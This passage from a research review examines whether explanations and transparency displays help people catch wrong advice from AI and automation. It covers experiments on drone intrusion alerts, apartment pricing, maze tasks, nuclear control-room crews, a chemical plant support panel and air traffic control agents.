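A more recent experiment recorded what people thought both before and after they saw an explanation. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people to check alerts from software that looks for cyberattacks on drones. All had experience with AI or machine learning, but the study did not require experience operating drones. Each person checked the same 20 alerts. The software had judged 14 of them correctly and six wrongly.

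One group saw only the software's verdict. Another also had a dashboard with SHAP scores, charts of how each input affects the prediction, examples of what would have changed the verdict, and a tool for trying other inputs. The last group could question a language model, Llama 3.1, about the same material. The results were:

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
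| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the software's right one | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Accuracy rose with both kinds of explanation. However, anyone who always agreed with the software would have been right on 14 of the 20 alerts, or 70%, and the people with the language model did only one percentage point better. As the bottom row shows, people with explanations also more often gave up a correct judgment because the software disagreed, a drawback that the accuracy figures don't show.

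If each decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict, however, the totals in the top two rows imply that people accepted about 4.2 of the six wrong verdicts both without explanations and with the dashboard, and about 4.8 with the language model. The dashboard would then have had no net effect on how many failures people caught. Some people abandoned correct judgments, but others must have made up for it, for example by rejecting a wrong verdict that they had first accepted. This can't be checked directly because Nguyen and colleagues don't report the rejection rate for the six wrong alerts.

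The bottom row also rests on few decisions, because it covers only the alerts that each person had first judged correctly, at most six per person. The statistical tests compared all three groups together, so they don't establish that the language model was worse than the dashboard. The language model's users rated its explanations slightly higher than the dashboard's users rated theirs, at 4.10 compared with 3.90, but made slightly fewer correct decisions.

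### Diagnosing a failure that people already know about

Explanations worked much better in an experiment that asked people an easier question. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a simple video game whose recipes could include lava or milk straight from a cow. They then moved, blocked or removed an object in the game. Training had included no such changes, and the researchers had deliberately made the agents too inflexible to cope with them.

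Seventy people were told that the agent had failed, or had done the task inefficiently, and were asked why. They all watched a video of each attempt and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent would have needed to see to choose the right action. A second model, trained to run the game backwards from a desired result, produced these pictures. To answer, people chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

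| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| All four cases | 65% | 27% |

The pictures did not make people noticeably slower. They also let a reader compare the expected scene with the actual one, which is much easier than inferring a fault from a list of attribution scores. For the cooling valve, a similar display could show the controller's predicted flow rate beside the sensor's measurement.

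However, the experiment tested diagnosis, not detection. Participants knew that every agent had a problem, so they didn't have to notice that something was wrong and couldn't raise a false alarm. Their task was closer to that of an accident investigator, or a developer with a failed test run, than to an operator's. Participants who saw the pictures also reported more trust than the others, even though every agent they had watched had done badly. If a display had the same effect in a control room, it could help people diagnose a known failure but make new failures harder to catch.

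### Transparent models and large errors

Rudin's remedy is to replace the opaque model with one that people can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reading a model helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model.

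The model was a linear formula, such as $350,000 for each bathroom plus an amount for each square foot. Each person saw a version with either two inputs or eight, and saw either the formula or only its prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone, except for one unusual apartment, so any difference between the people who saw the formula and those who didn't had to come from the display.

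As expected, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow its predictions more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The experimenters then introduced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced it because the formula adds the full amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. People who could see the formula also estimated the price of a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, less accurately than those who couldn't. People who had no model estimated its price more accurately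 than those who had one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the unusual apartment because they were concentrating on the formula, and their other experiments support this. When people had to estimate every price before seeing the model, those who then saw the formula corrected the model's errors better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

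The participants were members of the public doing a short task for a flat fee, and an engineer reading a valve policy has more time and more reason to be careful. Still, engineers will recognise the kind of fault in the formula. Every number in it is reasonable, and the error comes from a missing rule. The small valve tree similarly has no branch for a stuck pressure sensor, and a reader who checks the existing branches will find that each does what it should.

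The results suggest that warning operators on screen when the current state is unusual would help more than showing them the model. When there is time, asking operators for their judgment before showing the advice may also help.

### When an explanation is cheap to check

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known evidence that explanations increase overreliance. Participants did tasks such as deciding whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, even when a person had written the explanations.

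Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, accept such findings but dispute the usual interpretation that people are by nature too lazy or too trusting to check the AI's advice. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Reading an explanation of a review takes about as much work as reading the review, so the explanation doesn't make checking any easier and people don't check. If the task were much harder and the explanation just as easy to read, checking should become worthwhile.

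In one maze task, people had to say which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted the route to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in the 10-by-10 and 25-by-25 mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the 50-by-50 mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that it would also have an effect in the 25-by-25 mazes, so this part of the theory failed its test. Their later results fit the theory better. Overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted route instead of a list of directions like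 "left, up, right". It also fell when people earned more for a correct answer.

The two sets of results are compatible. In a large maze, finding the exit is hard but checking a marked route is easy, because the explanation contains the evidence for the answer. In the review task, the reader already has the evidence and can judge it about as easily without help.

Attribution scores don't fit the favourable case very well. An operator who reads that temperature contributed 30 points to the valve opening and pressure 20 can't check from those scores whether 70% is the right opening. A predictive controller's plan is closer to the marked route. If it shows the vessel cooling to 72 °C over the next ten minutes with the pump at full power, an operator who knows the pump is broken can see that the plan will fail.

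Even then, explanations had an advantage in the maze experiments that they wouldn't have in a plant, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error. A plan based on a wrong model of the plant can look sensible.

Another way to get people to check advice is to force them, for example by making them wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that such measures reduced overreliance in earlier work, but that people also followed less of the correct advice. People performed best in the versions they liked and trusted least.

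### What an explanation can add

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a recent meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, about half of them with explanations. The meta-analysis found that providing an explanation did not significantly improve the quality of decisions. An average like this combines tasks as different as the large maze and the beer reviews, and in it a gain on right advice can cancel a loss on wrong advice.

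Guo and colleagues try to work out in advance where an explanation could help. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each situation goes with each piece of information. Let $s$ be the true situation, $a$ the action, $u(a,s)$ the value of taking that action in that situation, and $v$ the information available. The best achievable average is then

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid v\big]\Big].$$

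Software computes an explanation $Z$ from the model's inputs $X$ and its prediction $\hat Y$. An ideal decision-maker who already has both can therefore learn nothing from it:

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}.$$

In the valve example, an operator who reasoned perfectly would gain nothing from the scores of 30 and 20 if she could already see 80 °C, 6 bar and the recommended opening of 70%. Real operators don't reason perfectly, so an explanation may still help by drawing attention to something on the screen that they had missed. It can also help when the screen doesn't show all the inputs. If the controller reads 40 sensors and the screen shows six, an explanation that names a coolant-flow sensor among the other 34 gives the operator new information, though showing her the reading itself would probably be better.

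The next step is to find out what people already know. Guo and colleagues take the decisions $A$ that people make without the explanation and calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from having the explanation as well:

$$R_{A,Z}-R_A.$$

If this is near zero, the explanation by itself contains almost nothing useful that people hadn't already put into their decisions. It could then help only by getting them to use the inputs better.

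Guo and colleagues applied this measure to data from two earlier studies. In the review data from Bansal and colleagues, nearly all the explanations had a value close to zero. Their effects on people's accuracy were also small, from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this disappointing result before anyone ran the experiment.

In the other study, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without explanations. There the explanations contained more that people hadn't used, and accuracy rose:

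| Explanation of the AI's prediction | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME heat map over the words | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Random heat map | 7 | 3 to 10 |

The random heat map highlighted arbitrary words and contained no information about the model, yet it produced most of the gain. The highlighting may have made people read the reviews more carefully, or they may have accepted more of the AI's predictions because an explanation of any kind made the predictions look better founded. If a trial compares an explanation only with no explanation, researchers can attribute a gain to the explanation's information about the model when it has another cause. Experiments with people therefore need random explanations as a control, just as tests of faithfulness do.

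Guo and colleagues argue that a general statement about the system can help people even if it doesn't let them verify the advice, which other researchers hold an explanation must do. For example, an operator who learns that a controller is unreliable above 85 °C may pay more attention to her own knowledge of the plant, even though the statement doesn't specify how to set the valve. This is plausible, but the reanalysis doesn't test a warning of this kind.

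Their reanalysis scores decisions by accuracy, but the formula accepts any value for $u$, including one that penalizes missed failures more than needless rejections. Suppose that, in the opening example's 1,000 decisions, a missed failure loses five points and a needless rejection loses one. Without explanations, the operators lose 200 points through needless rejections and 400 through missed failures, or 600 in total. With explanations, they lose 80 and 700, or 780 in total. The group with explanations is therefore more accurate but scores worse. The experimenters could have known which score mattered before they recruited anyone.

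## Studies of operators in control-room and air traffic simulators

In most experiments on wrong advice, a person judges one case at a time on a screen, and nothing changes until they answer. A reactor crew supervises a plant that keeps running while they think, with much of it already automated. Simulators can reproduce these conditions. Since 1997, two decades before the first paper on SHAP, the Halden Reactor Project in Norway has used them to study how operators deal with automation.

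### What a transparency display reports

Human factors researchers use the term "automation transparency" for their own remedy for automation that people misunderstand. It means showing operators what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

A transparency display for conventional automation can be exact. Suppose an interlock, a device that blocks unsafe actions, stops a pump from starting while the pressure is above 5 bar. An engineer wrote that rule, so the screen can print it beside the current reading, and an operator can work out that the pump will start at 4.9 bar. An attribution for a learned pump controller might instead give pressure a score of 0.6. That score is an estimate and depends on a baseline, and the operator can't use it to work out what happens at 4.9 bar. Evidence that transparency displays help operators therefore doesn't yet show that attributions help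 them.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) sort automation into glass, black and translucent boxes in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy. Operators can see into a glass box, a category that includes inherently interpretable models, but not into a black box. A translucent box is opaque but comes with a simplified rationale, so a model with a post-hoc explanation on the operator's screen would belong in this category. The three researchers knew of no established method for designing translucent displays at the time.

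A display can show exactly what the automation is doing and still be wrong about the aircraft. The same report describes the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Before two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor fed it a false angle. The software did what its designers intended, but neither the pilots' training nor their manual had mentioned it. If a message had said that MCAS was acting on a steep angle, the angle would have been wrong, but the message would still have shown the pilots which reading to doubt.

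### Three experiments with licensed nuclear crews

The most realistic tests of transparency are the three experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). Licensed operating crews ran a full-scope simulator, which simulates a whole nuclear plant.

The first two experiments studied automation of individual components. This included interlocks, controllers that hold a temperature or pressure steady, protections that keep safety-critical values within limits, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence. The transparent versions showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, added detailed displays for following controllers and programs, and gave verbal and visual messages about what the automation was doing. Crews had to operate the plant and respond when something went wrong.

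In the third experiment, the automation carried out the procedures for a cold start-up itself, while the operators monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. In the condition without transparency, they had to infer what it was doing from the plant's readings. The transparency condition added two displays that showed the current step, any alerts, the remaining actions and a history of earlier ones.

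*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), gives the direction of the effects but not their size. Situation awareness in the table means knowing what is happening in the plant and what will happen next. The middle column covers two experiments, so an effect listed there may have appeared in only one.

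| Effect of transparency on | Component automation (Experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure automation (Experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to plant upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of process deviations | Better | Worse |
| Achievement of operating goals | Better | No difference |
| Perceived workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in Experiment 2 only | No difference |
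| Checks of system information | Not listed | Fewer |

Situation awareness improved when the verbal feedback included both what had failed and why, but not when it only named the failed equipment. In both experiments, however, operators rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, which may measure confidence more than knowledge.

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency works for component automation, but they warn designers not to assume that it also works for automation that behaves like an agent. A learned controller that runs several valves and compressors at once looks more like the agent-like automation in their third experiment than the component automation in the first two.

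### Why the third experiment came out differently

In their 2020 report, Skraaning and colleagues cite the third experiment as showing that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Distraction fits the results better than overload. The crews reported no extra workload, but they noticed fewer deviations and checked less, as one would expect if they were watching the automation instead of the plant.

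The position of the information may also matter. An operator looking at a valve can see beside it that a controller is closing it, whereas operators in the third experiment had to divide their attention between the plant and the extra displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues recommend that designers consider putting such information into the displays operators already use. Position can't be the entire explanation, since the component experiments also had some dedicated displays.

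The messages also differed in content. A message that a protection has tripped gives information about the plant, while a message that the start-up program has reached a certain step gives information about the program, and a pump may have failed without the program detecting it.

There are more mundane explanations. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 talk by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes the third experiment, run in 2009, as complicated. The experiment also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, and the operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. These factors could have hidden a modest benefit, but they explain less well why detection got worse. The cause remains unsettled because nobody has repeated the experiment with trained crews and the same information built into the main displays.

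The wider literature is more favourable. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021, mostly on military drones and robots, and see an overall trend towards better awareness and performance, usually without extra workload. In one experiment that bears directly on overreliance, people given more transparency accepted more of an automated agent's correct proposals and rejected more of its incorrect ones. A similar study reported more correct responses. However, one experiment found slower responses to an agent's plans for unmanned vehicles, two found more mental workload, and several found no gain in situation awareness. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other laypeople, and only four used experts. The three nuclear experiments, which count as one of those four, produced their mixed results with professional plant operators.

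### Does more automation make failures worse?

The case for transparency usually starts from a general claim about automation. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. Height represents the "degree of automation", which rises as a system moves from assessing a situation to deciding and acting, and as it does more of the work at each stage. A collision-avoidance aid that shows nearby aircraft has a low degree, while one that orders the pilot to climb has a high one. The theory predicts that a higher degree improves performance when the automation is right but worsens it when the automation fails, because people stop following what is going on.

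A meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey supported both parts of this claim. It also found that situation awareness fell as the degree of automation rose, but Wickens calls that effect weak and notes that a correlation doesn't establish the cause.

In one experiment, participants moved a simulated robotic arm to a target by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They practiced for hours and then completed six trials in which everything worked. In the seventh, wrong coordinates made the line lead into a table, and the proximity warning failed at the same time. The autopilot gave the best results in the normal trials and the worst in the failed one. The line alone helped in the normal trials and did little harm in the failed one.

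Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that any of this holds for expert crews. They reanalysed four studies from nuclear simulators:

- In the 2009 experiment they searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases. After process experts had examined these, they concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.
- In a 1998 study they tried to calculate how automated each of six realistic scenarios was. By choosing a suitable index, they could justify almost any classification.
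- In a French experiment on automated procedures, more automation made routine work more efficient, $F(2,10)=6.80$. It had no detectable effect on the response to failure, on awareness or on workload.
- In a second experiment on procedures, at Halden, situation awareness went up with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction.

The French result is weak evidence against the theory. The numbers in brackets imply a tiny sample, six people if each worked at all three degrees of automation. An experiment that small could detect only a very large decline. Jamieson and Skraaning's table of studies lists the participants as licensed operators, but elsewhere in the same talk they say that most were engineers and that the participants worked alone instead of in crews.

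The Halden result is harder to dismiss, but it is also smaller than it looks. The talk gives $F(3,63)=2.68$ and an effect size of 0.30 for situation awareness. The usual formula for the share of variation explained, with $d_1$ and $d_2$ standing for the two numbers in brackets, is

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{d_1F}{d_1F+d_2}.$$

It reproduces the two other effect sizes reported for that experiment but gives 0.11 for situation awareness. The result is also of borderline statistical significance.

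The theory may still not transfer from the laboratory to real plants, and the 1998 study may be the best reason to doubt that it does. A plant designer can do little with a rule that relates failures to the degree of automation if nobody can say how automated a real scenario is. Experts may also be able to keep track of a plant because they have advantages that students in a laboratory lack, such as years of training and a colleague at the next desk. None of this shows that licensed crews respond well when automation fails. Whichever side is right, a team that wants to give a learned controller more authority would have to test how the crew responds to a failure at that level of authority.

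### A vertical display for air traffic controllers

If people respond badly to automation failures because they have lost track of what is happening, a better display should help them without losing the benefit of the automation. Wickens calls this a "free lunch" and reports a test of it from Fitri Trapsilawati's work in Singapore.

All 48 participants had experience of air traffic control. An aid detected when two aircraft were on course to pass too close and recommended a manoeuvre, such as a climb. The aid was wrong in one of six trials. This error came after several blocks of traffic in which the aid was always right, and the recommended manoeuvre would have sent the aircraft into the path of a third. Half the participants had the usual radar picture, seen from above, and the other half also had a side view that showed altitudes.

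Without the side view, participants resolved far fewer conflicts when the aid first failed than when it was right. The side view greatly reduced this drop and slightly improved routine performance. It also improved their answers to questions about the traffic, such as what a named flight's relative altitude was.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants displays to help people catch failures. But the side view doesn't explain the aid, since it would look the same if the aid's advice were random. It showed controllers the evidence they needed to judge the climb themselves, much as the highlighted route did in the large mazes used by Vasconcelos and colleagues. A list of scores with altitude as the largest contributor to the recommendation would not have shown them the third aircraft.

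The experiment has two limitations. Each participant could experience a first failure only once, so each half of the sample supplied at most 24 first failures, and one person's result changes the success rate in that half by about four percentage points. Wickens says that the full experiment remains to be done, because this one did not test the failure of an aid that only assesses the situation.

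### An AI support panel in a chemical control room

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied something closer to a learned controller. They simulated the control room of a formaldehyde plant and had participants handle three fault scenarios, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In one, a tank lost its automatic pressure control. In another, a cooling problem escalated, setting off a flood of alarms and threatening to overheat the reactor.

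Both groups had written procedures on the screen. One group also had a panel that named the root cause of the predicted failure, picked out the relevant steps and suggested a setting for the controller. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge found the cause, and a reinforcement learning agent calculated the setting. The panel displayed the exact setting if it fell within a range that the probabilistic model also supported, and otherwise displayed only the range.

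The paper reports 47 participants, but its groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48. It calls the participants operators in the simulation but doesn't give their occupations, so the results can't be assumed to apply to plant staff.

People with the panel reacted and recovered sooner, followed the prescribed actions more accurately, had fewer alarms and reported less workload. The plant ended in about the same state in both groups. The group without the panel got a better grade for overall performance, although the paper in one place defines that grade by recovery time, which was shorter with the panel. The abstract says that the system increased situational awareness, but it was lower in the group with the panel. Abbas and colleagues compare the groups' averages on a chart, without significance tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

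Wickens would predict this pattern of faster work with less awareness. The experiment can't show whether the lower awareness mattered, because Abbas and colleagues never deliberately made the AI give wrong suggestions. They treated its suggestions as optimal and measured participants partly by how closely they followed them. Someone who copied every number without looking at the plant would have scored very well on that measure. A single trial in which the AI identified the wrong root cause would have been more informative about safety than the rest of the comparison.

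### Air traffic controllers thinking aloud

Project Bluebird, the partnership that trained a reinforcement learning agent on its copy of London's airspace, has also tested two other agents with air traffic controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes these agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and flight levels, and adjusts them with an optimisation algorithm until the plan is safe and efficient. Neither agent is a trained neural network, so both can display what they actually used to make a decision.

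In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues report what controllers said while they watched the agents direct simulated traffic. For a selected aircraft, the screen marked the other traffic that limited where it could safely go. For Falcon, it also drew the complete plans. The screen listed recent instructions in both cases.

The marks let controllers find mistakes. They saw that Hawk had treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, and pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". The display showed them that Hawk was too cautious and why, so a developer could change the rule about catching up.

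The people watching still could not work out why Hawk kept steering one aircraft when a competent controller would already have returned it to its own navigation.

Falcon's plans gave the controllers more information but were harder to use. The controllers valued seeing what the agent planned to do, but one described the display as "a lot to interpret" because it covered all the other flights as well. A single planned route past one aircraft may be easy to check, but when an optimiser has adjusted many routes together, checking one means checking several. The study can't separate the effect of the display from that of the agent, because Falcon's behaviour is also more complicated than Hawk's.

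The controllers trusted the system less after it made repeated mistakes, and a good display should make that possible. They also distrusted some behaviour that was safe but fell short of their professional standards. Think-aloud comments can't show whether that distrust was justified.

Procter and colleagues call the findings preliminary and don't say how many controllers took part. Nobody watched the agents without the marks, so the controllers might have noticed Hawk's caution anyway. The controllers also only had to watch and comment. A controller with 15 aircraft on frequency has less time to wonder why an agent treats one of them as relevant. Carvell and colleagues note that no system in operation yet automates controllers' decisions, so these sessions can't be compared with working practice.

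### What the simulators have not tested

Realism changed the results in the nuclear experiments. Crews had to monitor a plant, and the time they spent on a display about the automation led them to miss deviations. A task in which the explanation is the only thing on the screen can't reveal this effect. Experts can also use their knowledge to recognize wrong advice, whereas a layperson would not know that 12 knots is negligible.

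Each crew can have only one first failure, so these studies need many crews. Suppose explanations cut the share of crews that reject wrong advice from 60% to 30%, as in the earlier invented example. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 40 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a change, and few simulator programmes can recruit 80 licensed crews. When a small study finds no difference, as the French one did, the explanation may have had no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect it.

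None of these simulator studies showed attribution scores to operators while a learned controller was failing. The nuclear experiments used conventional automation, the side-view display showed traffic rather than attribution scores, the chemical plant's AI was designed to be correct, and the two air traffic agents did not use machine learning. The intensive care simulation came closest, but the researchers, not a failing model, produced the wrong doses.

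*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) distinguishes elementary failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from systemic ones, which are more relevant to this report. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed on a faulty sensor's readings, hide a broken component by compensating for it, or run outside the conditions it was built for. The Halden researchers plan to confront single operators with systemic failures in a simulator of a small reactor and test ways to help them. The experiments rely on the automation already built into that simulator, so testing attributions on a failing learned controller would need a separate study.
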